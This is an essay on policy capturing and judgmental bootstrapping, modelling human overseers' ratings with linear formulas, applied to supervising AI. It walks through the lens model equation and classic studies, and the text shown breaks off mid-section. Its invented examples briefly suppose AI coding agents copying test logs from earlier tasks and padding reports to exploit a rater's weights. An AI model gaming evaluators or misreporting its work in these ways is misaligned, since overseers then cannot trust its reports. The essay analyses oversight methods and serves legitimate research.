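# Modelling human overseers' judgments to supervise AI

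## What does it mean to capture an overseer's judgment policy?

Policy capturing is a method from the psychology of judgment. A researcher collects many judgments by one person, records the information available to that person in each case, and fits a formula, usually a weighted sum, that predicts the judgments from that information. Researchers have applied it since the 1950s to tasks such as medical diagnosis, graduate admissions and factory planning. It is also relevant to supervising AI systems, which depends on overseers, the people whose judgments of a system's work help to train it, select among its outputs or approve them.

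AI systems produce far more code, answers and reports than people can check carefully. Expert judgment is slow and therefore expensive. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001), a review of the method, cites a researcher who needed four months to go through data on 25 people and decide which of them were most likely to commit suicide. People are also inconsistent, often rating the same case differently a week later. AI safety researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of keeping supervision meaningful when the work exceeds the supervisors' time or, in harder cases, their ability.

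One proposal is to have people judge a sample of the work, fit a model to their judgments, and use the model to judge the rest. AI developers already do this with reward models, neural networks trained on human ratings.

The US Air Force came to the same idea for much the same reason. In the 1950s, researchers at Lackland Air Force Base in Texas wanted to assign personnel to jobs so as to maximise the total value to the service. They recognised this as a standard linear programming problem, but solving it required a value for every person in every job, and nobody had those values. The Air Force had counsellors who placed people by judgment. Joe Ward, one of the researchers, recalls in the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* (1995) that the team decided to fit regression equations to the counsellors' decisions and use the predictions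 as the missing values. They called this capturing the counsellors' policy. Ward says explicitly that the plan assumed the counsellors were probably doing something to raise the value of the placements. If the counsellors had been placing people badly, the predicted values would have reflected the same bad judgment.

### How a policy-capturing study works

A study begins with a list of cues, the numbers or categories that a judge can use as information about a case. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960), an early and much-cited account of the method, requires that every case have values on the same set of cues and that each cue's values be ordered from less to more. The judge sees only these values, so any stable pattern in the judgments must come from them. The study therefore leaves out whatever a clinician would have picked up in an interview, which Hoffman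 conceded might matter.

Judges do not always know which cues influence them. An interviewer may believe they consider only job skills when the candidate's height or accent also affects their judgment. Armstrong therefore advises choosing cues by asking several experts what they use, then adding anything else that could plausibly have an influence. He also recommends keeping the final list short, since regression seldom works well with more than about five cues.

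The researcher next chooses the cases, which can be real or constructed. In real cases, the cues tend to be correlated. Longer reports may also be better documented, for example, which makes it hard to tell from the regression whether the judge likes length or documentation. A researcher who constructs the cases can remove this correlation. Armstrong's rough guidance is to use at least 20 constructed cases or more than 100 real ones. But constructed cases can be unrealistic, such as a ten-page report with no evidence, and a judge's reaction to a combination they never see at work may be a poor guide to how they usually judge. Thomas Stewart, a judgment researcher whose remarks the Brunswik Society also collects, criticizes policy-capturing studies for this problem.

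The judge then rates the cases. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled five decades of related studies covering 259 judgment tasks, in which the average participant made 88 judgments. The researcher should repeat some cases without telling the judge, to measure how consistent the judge's ratings are. Many published studies skip this step, but without it nobody can tell whether a poor fit reflects a poor formula or an erratic judge.

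With the ratings in hand, the researcher regresses them on the cues. The usual model is linear:

predicted judgment = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ

Here X₁ to Xₖ are the values of the k cues, a is a constant, and each b is the weight on one cue. Least-squares regression chooses the constant and weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual judgments. The fitted formula is the captured policy, an explicit model of the judge that gives a predicted judgment for any set of cue values. Because regression can also fit chance patterns in the sample, the last step is to test the formula on cases that weren't used to fit it.

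In Hoffman's study, two judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues, then rated the same profiles again several days later. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.876 for the first judge and 0.836 for the second. The best weighted sum of the cues correlated with their judgments at 0.948 and 0.829 after a correction for overfitting, and at 0.937 and 0.837 on a separate sample of profiles.

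So the formula agreed with the first judge better than that judge agreed with themselves. This can happen because two ratings by the same person both contain random error, while a formula's output contains none. The highest correlation a formula can be expected to reach is the square root of the repeat correlation, which is about 0.94 for the first judge and 0.91 for the second. The weighted sum reached this ceiling for the first judge but not for the second. Hoffman calculated that 17.7% of the variance in the second judge's judgments lay outside the linear model, even after allowing for the judge's unreliability.

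### An example with three cues

Suppose an overseer reads the reports that an AI coding agent writes at the end of each task, and rates each one from 0 to 100 for how well the agent did the work. The researcher records three cues:

- E, how many of the report's ten main claims come with evidence such as a test log (0 to 10)
- P, the number of unsolved problems that the report admits to (0 to 5)
- L, the length in pages (1 to 10)

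The overseer rates 120 reports, 20 of them twice, and the regression gives this (invented) result:

predicted rating = 30 + 5E − 4P + 2L

With the other two cues held fixed, the score is 5 points higher for each additional claim with evidence, 4 points lower for each additional admitted problem, and 2 points higher for each additional page. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* defends reading the raw weights this way, on the grounds that they should stay the same when the correlations among the cues change.

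For a report with E = 8, P = 1 and L = 6, the formula gives 30 + 40 − 4 + 12 = 78. The overseer gave this report 82 on first reading and 73 a week later, while the formula gives 78 both times and can score the next ten thousand reports just as consistently. However, someone or something has to supply the cue values. A program can count pages, but if a person has to read the whole report to find out which claims have evidence behind them, the captured policy saves very little reading.

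### Captured policy, outcome model and stated rule

Three different formulas could claim to describe how to rate these reports, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

The researcher fitted the captured policy above to the overseer's ratings. An outcome model uses the same cues to predict the outcome, which is the true state of affairs that a judgment is supposed to match. Suppose engineers later audit all 120 tasks in full and score the quality of the work. Regressing the audit scores on the three cues might give 25 + 5E + 2P, with no weight on length and a positive weight on admitted problems, because agents that admit problems tend to have done more careful work.

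The stated rule is what the overseer says they do. This overseer says that evidence counts most, unsolved problems count against a report, and length doesn't matter. On the same scale, this rule is roughly 40 + 5E − 4P.

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with evidence (E) | 8 | 8 |
| Problems admitted (P) | 1 | 3 |
| Pages (L) | 6 | 3 |
| Captured policy | 78 | 64 |
| Stated rule | 76 | 68 |
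| Outcome model | 67 | 71 |

The captured policy and the stated rule both rank report A above report B. The captured policy scores A 14 points higher, but the stated rule accounts for only 8 of those points. The other 6 come from length, which the overseer denies using. The outcome model ranks B first. If the developer used the captured policy to choose between the two agents, it would pick the worse one at least as reliably as the overseer would.

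To compare a stated rule with a captured policy in numbers, Hoffman asked judges to divide 100 points among the cues according to their importance. The fitted weights need converting before they can stand beside those points, since a cue that hardly varies cannot move the ratings much however large its weight. When the cues are uncorrelated, the conversion multiplies each weight by the standard deviation of its cue, squares the product, and expresses it as a share of the total. With standard deviations of 2, 1.5 and 2.5 for E, P and L, the products are 10, 6 and 5, the squares are 100, 36 and 25, and the shares are 62%, 22% and 16%. The overseer might have said 75, 25 and 0. Of Hoffman's two judges of intelligence, one divided the points much as the regression did, while the other was well off on three of the nine cues. (Whether the fitted weights describe anyone's actual reasoning is a further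 question, and Hoffman was careful not to assume that they do.)

Policy capturing can also start from a rule that judges state. Ward later developed policy specifying, in which judges write a formula, look at the scores it produces and adjust it until the scores seem right. He thought this method suited rules in which one cue changes the meaning of another. Judges found such rules hard to express through ratings alone.

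Corn judging provides a real case with all three formulas. At American corn shows in the early twentieth century, judges picked the ears that were supposed to make the best seed. The stated rule, on their score cards, was that an ear should be about ten inches long. In 1923 Henry A. Wallace published an analysis of such judges, using ratings that a researcher named Hughes had collected for 500 ears. By Armstrong's account, the judges largely agreed with one another, and a model of the typical judge tracked their ratings closely but had only a small correlation with actual yield. The model showed that the judges put too much weight on length. On outcomes, *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn* (Love and Wentz, 1917) found that the length of the seed ear was no use in predicting yield, and that average circumference was the only measured feature of the ear significantly related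 to it. So the judges roughly followed their stated rule but were mostly wrong about which ears would yield well. Hughes did not report how accurate the judges' own predictions were, so we can't tell whether the model predicted yield better or worse than they did.

### Two different ways to lose to a formula

The best-known research comparing formulas with experts is mostly about outcome models. It goes back to psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* compares clinical prediction, in which a person combines the data by informal thought, with mechanical prediction, in which a fixed procedure such as an equation combines them. Across 136 studies, the mechanical method was almost always as good or better. Grove,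 Zald and colleagues' *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis of studies on health and behaviour, found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. Experts who were given the formula's prediction to work from still predicted less accurately than the formula, according to Rorer's *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*.

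A standing worry is that these experiments are unlike the conditions in which clinicians normally work, and *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared (2004)*, a statistician's notes on the field, leaves that question open. Even taken at face value, the results don't show that a model of a judge outperforms that same judge, because the equations in this literature typically got their weights from outcomes. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes the winning models in Meehl's line of research as ones whose weights optimally predict the criterion, that is, the outcome. Such a formula uses a record of how past cases turned out, which the expert may never have seen in usable form, so its success is not very surprising. A captured policy is built only from the expert's own judgments, so its success would be much more surprising. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting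 the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, distinguished the two kinds of model and reported that both had beaten human judges.

In AI supervision, the distinction determines which method a developer can use. Armstrong recommends modelling the expert when data on outcomes are missing or poor, and modelling the outcomes directly when those data are good. A developer who can check an agent's work against a reliable test has little need for a model of an overseer's opinion. The captured policy is for the remaining work, where a person's judgment is the best evidence available and the developer is least likely to find out if that judgment was wrong.

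### Where the method came from

Wallace's corn study had no immediate successors. Later research instead began with the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who in the 1940s and 1950s described a judge as someone who must infer the true state of affairs from imperfect cues, as if through a lens. Kenneth Hammond applied this idea to clinical judgment in 1955. Hoffman and colleagues at the Oregon Research Institute then spent more than a decade studying how judges use cues. According to Rorer, they wanted to find out what the decision maker does, as opposed to how well. Dawes gave the name "bootstrapping" to replacing a judge with the judge's own captured policy. Forecasters now call this "judgmental bootstrapping" because statisticians use "bootstrapping" for an unrelated resampling technique. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied it together with model assistance in *Improving out-of-population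 prediction*.

The Air Force version of policy capturing modelled only the judge. Brunswik's followers insisted on modelling the outcome from the same cues as well, and Karelaia and Hogarth set the two equations side by side:

judgment = bₛ₁X₁ + bₛ₂X₂ + … + bₛₖXₖ + eₛ

outcome = bₑ₁X₁ + bₑ₂X₂ + … + bₑₖXₖ + eₑ

Both lines use the same cues, but the weights may differ, as they did for the corn judges. The term eₛ is the part of the judgments that the weighted sum fails to predict. A captured policy discards all of eₛ, which includes the effects of fatigue, mood and misreading but may also include real knowledge about the case that the cues leave out.

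## How can a model of a judge be more accurate than the judge?

A captured policy, which is a model fitted to a judge's judgments, differs from the judge only in leaving out eₛ, the part of those judgments that the model doesn't predict. If eₛ is mostly error, the model can be more accurate than the judge.

Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) introduced the idea with the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre, whose risk ratings correlate at about .40 with what callers go on to do. The centre has no usable records of outcomes, but Goldberg thought the correlation could be raised to .50 without collecting them, because boredom, fatigue and distraction make the psychologist's ratings fluctuate. Those fluctuations have nothing to do with the callers and can only lower the correlation. They have much less effect on a formula fitted to the ratings, since each weight depends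 on many ratings and the errors in them mostly cancel.

### The lens model equation

To work out when the formula should replace the psychologist, Goldberg used an equation that Hammond and colleagues published in 1964 and that Ledyard Tucker rewrote in its present form the same year. It uses the regressions for judgments and outcomes together to break the judge's accuracy into parts:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

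- r_a is achievement, the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- R_e is predictability, the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues. It belongs to the task, and no judge can change it.
- R_s is consistency, the correlation between the judgments and the captured policy's predictions of them.
- G is matching, the correlation between the captured policy's predictions and the outcome model's. It is 1 when the judge's weights are proportional to the correct ones.
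- C is residual knowledge. Take what the captured policy fails to predict in the judgments and what the outcome model fails to predict in the outcomes; C is the correlation between the two.

"Consistency" is a slightly misleading name for R_s. An overseer may follow a rule of giving zero to every report without evidence, whatever its other merits, and never make an exception. R_s will still be below 1, because no weighted sum reproduces that rule exactly. So a low R_s can come from a judge who is erratic or from one who consistently follows a policy more complicated than a weighted sum.

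We can calculate G for the overseer in the three-cue example, who rated coding agents' reports on evidence, admitted problems and length. When each weight is multiplied by its cue's standard deviation, the overseer's weights are 10, −6 and 5, and the outcome model's are 10, 3 and 0. If the cues are uncorrelated, G is the sum of the products of the paired weights, divided by the square root of each set's sum of squares. That gives (100 − 18 + 0) / (√161 × √109), or about .62.

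The equation takes a few steps to derive. Judgments and outcomes are each the sum of a predicted part and a residual. If both are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the two parts have standard deviations of R_s and √(1 − R_s²) for the judgments, and R_e and √(1 − R_e²) for the outcomes. The correlation between judgments and outcomes is then the sum of four covariances. Two of them pair a predicted part with a residual, and these are zero because least-squares regression leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every cue and therefore with any weighted sum of the cues. The covariance of the two predicted parts is G·R_e·R_s, and the covariance of the two residuals is C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²).

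*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) describes the equation as a mathematical identity. It holds in any set of cases to which both regressions are fitted, so experiments can show how large its terms are but cannot refute it.

### What the captured policy gains and what it loses

A captured policy can go into the same equation as if it were a judge. A weighted sum of the cues predicts its output perfectly, so its R_s is 1, and the term with C in it disappears. G stays the same, because the captured policy uses the judge's weights. This gives:

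accuracy of the captured policy = G·R_e

Subtracting the judge's achievement gives Goldberg's formula for the difference:

G·R_e·(1 − R_s) − C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

The first part is the accuracy the captured policy gains by applying the judge's weights without deviation. The second is the accuracy it loses by discarding any valid knowledge that the weighted sum missed, such as a correct hunch about a case or a correct nonlinear rule. If C is zero, the captured policy's accuracy is r_a divided by R_s. For Goldberg's psychologist, with an R_s of .80, accuracy would rise from .40 to .50. C is negative if the judge's departures from the weighted sum tend to be in the wrong direction, and discarding them then increases accuracy further.

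Camerer (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics*, reports that in the few studies with the necessary data, only about 40% of the residual variance, the part of the judgments that the model discards, was unreliable. The judges would have repeated the rest if they had seen the same cases again. This doesn't show that the rest is knowledge, since judges can also repeat irrelevant quirks. But in one study of managers forecasting product sales and coupon redemptions, the residuals correlated at about .30 with actual outcomes, and averaging the managers' forecasts with those of a statistical model predicted substantially better than the model alone.

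### Two overseers

Suppose two overseers rate the same reports, with R_e = .80 and G = .80 for both. The first reads quickly at the end of long shifts, and the ratings vary a good deal for no reason. The second reads slowly, keeps to the same standards, and sometimes notices things that none of the cues record, such as a test log that an agent has copied from an earlier task. (All the numbers are invented.)

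| | First overseer | Second overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (R_s) | .70 | .95 |
| Residual knowledge (C) | .05 | .40 |
| Accuracy from the weighted sum (G·R_e·R_s) | .448 | .608 |
| Accuracy from residual knowledge | .021 | .075 |
| Overseer's achievement (r_a) | .47 | .68 |
| Captured policy's accuracy (G·R_e) | .64 | .64 |

The two captured policies are equally accurate because the overseers' weights match the correct ones equally well. Replacing the first overseer with the captured policy raises accuracy by .17. Replacing the second lowers it by .04, because that overseer had little inconsistency to remove and the policy does not detect the copied test logs that the overseer noticed.

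A developer who has only the ratings can't complete this table. R_s requires only judgments and cues, but G, R_e and C all require outcomes, and developers usually capture a policy because they lack outcomes. Repeated cases help a little, because the repeat correlation sets a ceiling on R_s. If R_s reaches that ceiling, as it did for Hoffman's first judge, there is no residual knowledge to lose. If R_s falls well short of it, the overseer is doing something systematic that the formula misses, and only outcomes can show whether it is worth keeping.

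### When the captured policy wins

Rearranging Goldberg's formula gives the value that C must exceed before the judge does better than the captured policy:

G × R_e/√(1 − R_e²) × √((1 − R_s)/(1 + R_s))

The threshold is about .45 for the first overseer, so even a fair amount of residual knowledge would not have been enough to reach it. For the second overseer it is only .17. As R_s approaches 1, the threshold falls towards zero, but so does the difference in accuracy between judge and model.

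The threshold also depends on the task. If the cues predict outcomes perfectly, residual knowledge can't improve on them, and the captured policy beats any judge who has a positive G and is less than perfectly consistent. If R_e is only .40, the first overseer's threshold drops from .45 to .15. The captured policy is therefore most likely to beat the judge when the cues predict outcomes well and the judge is erratic and knows little beyond the cues.

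Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, compared conditions of this kind with evidence from many studies and concluded that replacing judges with models of their judgments will improve judgments "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions." Camerer added that people without outcome data can therefore use the method blindly and be confident that it is improving predictions. Karelaia and Hogarth later found the same pattern in a larger set of tasks. The model's advantage over the judge grew with R_e, shrank with R_s and C, and was greatest where outcomes were more predictable than the judges.

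"Blindly" seems too strong for the supervision of AI. Kaufmann and Wittmann point out that Camerer's review included laboratory tasks, where the experimenter often generates the outcomes from the cues plus random noise, which leaves the judge nothing else to know. For this reason, Karelaia and Hogarth set C to zero for the many laboratory studies in their pool that did not report it. They also found that C was higher on average when judges had to work out the cue values for themselves (.13), as an overseer reading a long report must, than when judges received them as numbers (.03).

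### Averaging judges removes the same error

A developer could also compensate for an erratic overseer by hiring more overseers and averaging their ratings. Suppose five people rate every report. They all have the first overseer's weights and an R_s of .70, and for simplicity their departures from the weighted sum are independent random errors (so C is zero). The weighted sum accounts for .49 of the variance in each person's ratings, and error for .51. Averaging the five ratings leaves the first figure unchanged and cuts the error variance to a fifth, or .102. The R_s of the average is √(.49/.592), or .91, and its achievement is .64 × .91 = .58, compared with .45 for one person. With twenty overseers, achievement would be .62. The limit is .64, the accuracy of a single overseer's captured policy.

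Averaging many overseers' judgments can be more accurate than modelling them if the overseers know things that the cues leave out. The model discards that knowledge, but the average keeps whatever part of it they share. In Goldberg's study of 29 clinicians, the composite had an R_s of .89, against .77 for the typical clinician, and a C of .13, against .08. A model of the composite was no more accurate than the composite itself. An average of fewer judges still contains some error that a model can remove. Armstrong expects modelling to improve group judgments less than individual ones because averaging already removes error, but notes that Dawes still found a gain over the average rating of an admissions committee with a median of five raters.

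Averaging has another advantage when judges make different mistakes. One overseer might have standardised weights of 10, 3 and 5, which are too favourable to long reports, and a colleague might have weights of 10, 3 and −5, which are equally biased against them. Each has a G of .90. The average of their ratings has weights of 10, 3 and 0, the same as the outcome model, so its G is 1. A model of only one of these overseers would keep that person's bias about length. Herzog and Hertwig (2009) make the general point that averaging across individuals tends to cancel systematic as well as random errors.

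However, a composite judge takes a lot of experts' time, because every expert must rate every case. Goldberg suggested that where this time is scarce, one could fit a formula to the composite and use the formula from then on. The formula would benefit from the cancelling of individual biases, and the experts would only have to rate the sample used to fit it.

### Mistakes that the judges share

Now suppose that all the overseers resemble the one in the three-cue example, who rewards length and penalises agents for admitting problems. G is .62 for each of them and for their average. With R_e at .80, averaging their judgments or modelling their weights can't raise accuracy above .62 × .80, or about .50, because both methods work by raising R_s and this mistake lies in G. A formula with the correct weights would reach .80. Goldberg quotes a similar warning from 1965 by the psychologists Lee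 Cronbach and Goldine Gleser. A formula fitted to several judges corrects for their fluctuations and idiosyncrasies, but it reproduces any misconception they share about a piece of information.

Penalising admitted problems is the more serious part of the overseers' mistake. If they stopped rewarding length, G would rise only from .62 to .67, but if they instead stopped penalising admitted problems, it would rise to .86. We need the outcome model to find this out. The ratings alone would show only that the overseers agree with one another, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that they are right.

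Armstrong warns that a model of an expert who relies on the wrong relationships may be less accurate than the expert, because it applies the wrong rules more consistently. According to the equation, this consistency lowers accuracy only when G is negative, meaning that the judge's policy as a whole is negatively correlated with the outcome. When G is positive, consistency raises the overall correlation even if some of the weights are badly wrong, and the model can do worse than the judge only by discarding the judge's residual knowledge.

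But a policy with a higher overall correlation can still treat particular cases worse. Armstrong cites experiments in which academic reviewers were biased against papers with new findings, and remarks that researchers with new findings should hope the reviewing system is unreliable. Reports A and B from the earlier table show the same problem. The captured policy scores A 14 points higher, although B's agent did the better work. If the overseer has an R_s of .70 and normally distributed errors, the ratings contain random error with a standard deviation of about 13 points, so the overseer will put B first about 22% of the time, while the captured policy never will. The captured policy is more accurate over the whole set of reports, but under it, agents that candidly admit their problems lose the wins that the overseer's random error would occasionally have given them.

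### What the algebra assumes

The equation measures accuracy by correlation, which, as Karelaia and Hogarth note, amounts to penalising errors by their square and equally in both directions. Approving code with a serious security hole is usually much worse than rejecting good code, yet reliably catching one such hole in a thousand tasks may barely raise an overseer's r_a. A developer who cares most about rare disasters could therefore prefer the judge even where the model is more accurate by this measure.

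Correlation also doesn't measure whether ratings are too high or too low overall. Hall and Oppenheimer (2015), in *Error Parsing*, describe two hypothetical judges whose ratings correlate equally with the truth, although one judge's ratings are much further from it. If an overseer rates every report 15 points too high, the captured policy will too. This doesn't change how the reports rank, but it matters if the developer approves every report above a fixed score.

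Fixed score thresholds cause a further problem, because the standard deviation of a captured policy's predictions is only R_s times that of the judge's ratings. Suppose R_s is 0.7 and the first overseer's ratings are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. The captured policy's scores will then have a standard deviation of 14. About 7% of reports will get more than 90 from the overseer, but fewer than 2% will from the captured policy, so the developer would have to choose a new threshold.

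The captured policy can use only the cues that the modeller has recorded. Meehl called a decisive fact outside the formula a "broken leg" cue. Armstrong's example is a racehorse with a good record and a broken leg. Anyone at the track would notice the leg, but a model without a variable for the horse's health would not account for it. Armstrong adds that no researchers had found the problem to be serious in practice. However, they mostly studied judges who had little to go on except the listed cues, and the copied test logs are a "broken leg" cue. If the modeller learns what the overseer is reacting to and can record it, it becomes another cue, and the formula then preserves knowledge that had been in the residual.

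The four terms on the right-hand side of the equation depend on the mix of cases as well as on the judge. Hall and Oppenheimer point out that correlations among the cues can affect G more than the judge's weights do. Suppose that longer reports usually contain more evidence, with a correlation of .8. Length is then a fair stand-in for evidence, and the overseer in the three-cue example has a G of .75. If the agents start padding their reports so that the correlation disappears, G falls to .62, even though the overseer and the captured policy still use the same weights.

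When the mix of cases changes, the developer can ask people to judge a sample of the new cases and refit the formula to their judgments, without needing to know the outcomes. Hardy and colleagues tested a version of this with 1,440 Americans, who estimated average monthly high temperatures for cities in the United States, elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, and in the southern hemisphere. Some participants could consult a model trained only on US cities. Formulas fitted to the participants' estimates were more accurate than the estimates themselves, and the gain was largest for the southern cities, where the seasons are reversed and people presumably knew least.

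## How large has the advantage over the judge been?

In most studies the advantage has been small. The best-known measurement comes from Goldberg, who reanalysed ratings that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist used test profiles to rate 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. A profile consisted of 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long personality questionnaire. The outcome was the clinic's diagnosis, which was either psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or neurosis (a disturbance without that loss). Meehl had picked the task because clinicians believed that the meaning of one MMPI score depended heavily on the others, which should have made it a hard case for a weighted sum.

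The psychologists' ratings correlated with the diagnoses at .28 on average, and their captured policies at .31. If the ratings are roughly normal within each group, a typical psychologist shown one psychotic and one neurotic patient would rate the psychotic patient higher about 66% of the time, and the captured policy would do so about 68% of the time.

The gain was small but widespread. The models of 25 of the 29 psychologists (86%) beat the psychologists themselves, by up to .07, and none of the other four psychologists beat their own model by more than .01.

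Goldberg's averages for the lens model terms show why the gain was no larger. G was .68, R_e was .46, R_s was .77 and C was .08. Putting these into the difference formula gives:

- gain from perfect consistency: .68 × .46 × .23 = .072
- loss of residual knowledge: .08 × .89 × .64 = .046

The net gain is .026, or .028 in Goldberg's unrounded calculation. A C of only .08 cancelled almost two thirds of what consistency added. The test scores predicted the diagnoses poorly, which left a lot for other knowledge to explain.

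Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, identified some of that knowledge. The psychologists gave extra weight to whichever of the psychosis-related scores was highest, and did the same with the neurosis-related scores. This made sense, because under the diagnostic system of the time one strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis. A weighted sum can't express such a rule. The psychologists who relied on it more tended to have a higher C. Ganzach then added a term for the spread of each group of scores to the best linear formula for predicting the diagnoses. The formula's correlation with the diagnoses of new patients rose from .44 to .46, and from .41 to .45 when the two sets of patients swapped roles. So a modeller who looks for what a captured policy discards can recover some of it.

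### New cases and different judges

Goldberg also tested the models on new cases, fitting each one to a fraction of the patients and comparing its accuracy with the psychologist's on the rest. When he used half the patients, 86% of the models were still more accurate than their psychologists. This fell to 79% with a seventh of the patients and 72% with a tenth (86 patients), where the average gain was .02. At the clinic where the psychologists were most accurate, all 29 models were more accurate than their psychologists when Goldberg fitted them to the clinic's 200 patients. When he used only 33 of those patients, which is very few for estimating 11 weights, 62% were more accurate on the remainder and the average gain fell from .05 to .01.

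These losses are milder than those people usually associate with overfitting. A captured policy is fitted without using the outcomes, so it can't pick up chance patterns in them and can only get the judge's weights slightly wrong.

The choice of judge affected accuracy far more than the decision to model one. The individual psychologists' correlations ranged from .14 to .39, and their models' from .16 to .43. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of .35, and a model of that average had .33. Nobody could have told from the ratings alone whom to model. R_s was unrelated to accuracy, and the best and worst models both came from the psychologists who disagreed most with the group.

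Some of the outcomes were also contaminated. Ganzach explains that some clinics had the patient's MMPI results when they made the diagnosis, so the "true" answer was partly another clinician's reading of the same test. Goldberg marks three of the seven samples, with 300 patients in total, as free of this contamination. When samples are weighted by size, the models were about .04 ahead of the psychologists in the three samples known to be contaminated and about .02 behind in the three clean ones. This may be chance, since the whole deficit comes from one sample of 181 patients and the models led in the other two clean samples. Still, it makes Goldberg's result less secure than its fame suggests. An audit of an AI agent's work would have the same flaw if the engineers read the agent's own report before scoring the work.

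### Students, applicants and ellipses

According to Dawes, the first to suggest that a model might outdo its own judge were Yntema and Torgerson (1961), who tested the idea on an artificial task. People estimated the value of ellipses that varied in size, shape and shade, and learned the correct value after each estimate. The experimenters computed the value as ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stand for the three features. By the end of training, one participant's estimates correlated with the true values at .84, and a linear model of those estimates at .89. (Goldberg attributes the .84 to a single person, while Dawes gives it as the average.)

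The linear model won even though the true rule multiplied the features together, and Goldberg found this evidence very compelling for that reason. But the task favoured the model more than the multiplicative rule suggests. The value rises whenever any feature does, so the best weighted sum correlates with it at .97. With R_e that high, a person could know almost nothing about the value that a weighted sum would miss.

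Wiggins and Kohen (1971) used a real task, asking 80 psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois to predict other students' first-year graduate grades. The judges were given ten facts about each of 90 students, such as test scores, college grades and ratings by peers. All 80 models were far more accurate than the judges they were based on. Wiggins and two other colleagues repeated the study with 41 judges at the University of Oregon, where 40 of the 41 models beat their judges, but the average gain was only about a third as large.

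In the fourth study, Dawes (1971) examined the admissions committee of Oregon's psychology department. Faculty members rated, on a scale from "dropped out" to "outstanding", 111 students who had entered the programme between 1964 and 1967. Dawes compared these ratings with the committee's earlier opinion of the students, and with a model of the committee that used test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college.

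| Task | Judges | Judges' accuracy | Captured policies' accuracy | Best weighted sum (R_e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 29 psychologists | .28 | .31 | .46 |
| Graduate grades | 80 Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .69 |
| Graduate grades | 41 Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .69 |
| Later faculty ratings | 1 admissions committee | .19 | .25 | .54 |
| Value of ellipses | trained participants | .84 | .89 | .97 |

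Dividing a captured policy's accuracy by R_e gives the judges' G, which is about .72 for the Illinois students and .62 for the Oregon students. The Illinois students therefore had the better weights, but they predicted slightly worse. If neither group had much residual knowledge, the implied R_s is .66 for Illinois and .86 for Oregon, which would explain why modelling helped the Illinois students so much more.

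The admissions result is the weakest of the five. The committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, and according to Dawes's later account, the comparison that produced the .19 correlation could include only 23 of the 111 students. With 23 people, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −.24 to .56, so the study can't establish a difference of .06.

### The loan officers who seemed to win

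In 1976 Libby published an apparent counterexample. He asked 43 bank loan officers, some from small banks in Illinois and some from large ones in Philadelphia, to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They based their predictions on five financial ratios they had chosen. According to Dawes, the officers classified 44.4 firms correctly on average (74%) and their models 43.3 (72%). The difference was statistically significant, and 77% of the officers beat their own models. Libby suggested that these judges might have been too expert for the method to work.

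Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios had very skewed distributions. Suppose that most firms own between one and three times what they owe, and a few own twenty times what they owe. A loan officer probably sees little difference between firms at five and twenty, since both are safe. But a linear model has to treat the step from five to twenty as fifteen times as important as the step from one to two, and a handful of extreme firms can distort its weights. After Goldberg transformed the ratios to make their distributions roughly normal and refitted the models, 72% of the models beat their officers.

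So the same judgments and bankruptcies supported opposite conclusions, depending on how the modeller expressed the cues. A developer can make that choice without looking at outcomes, by trying several versions of a cue, such as the length of a report and its logarithm, and keeping whichever better predicts the overseer's ratings on reports outside the fitting sample. This would avoid the objection a sceptic could raise against Goldberg, that he knew which answer he was hoping for.

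Neither side did as well as the simplest alternative, the ratio of assets to liabilities. That ratio alone classified 48 of the 60 firms correctly (80%), and only nine of the 43 officers did better.

### What the pooled studies add up to

Karelaia and Hogarth's 2007 working paper collects the most results, from 78 papers. Judges' achievement averaged .55, and the accuracy of their captured policies averaged .64. That difference would raise the share of pairs ranked in the right order from about 69% to 72%.

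This gain of .09 is three times Goldberg's, but the mix of tasks probably inflates it. At least 208 of the 259 tasks were laboratory experiments, and three quarters of those involved only two or three cues. Karelaia and Hogarth found that the advantage was larger when the experimenter supplied the cue values, when the cues overlapped little, and when the judges were inexperienced. They also found some evidence that it was larger in the laboratory than in the field. An overseer who reads an agent's report has to extract the cues from overlapping information and may know the subject well, so most of the conditions for a large gain are missing. Karelaia and Hogarth also computed the models' accuracy as G·R_e, and noted that a proper test of it requires new cases.

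To stay closer to real working conditions, Kaufmann and Wittmann left out studies that gave judges feedback or a chance to learn, which excluded the ellipse task. That left 35 studies, with 52 tasks and 1,110 models of judges. The models' average gain over the judges was .07, with a 95% confidence interval from .01 to .13.

Their text counts 42 of the 52 tasks as wins for the models. The gains in their own table, which they round to two decimals, look less one-sided: 35 are positive, six are zero and 11 are negative. The median is .04. The average is higher because of a few very favourable studies:

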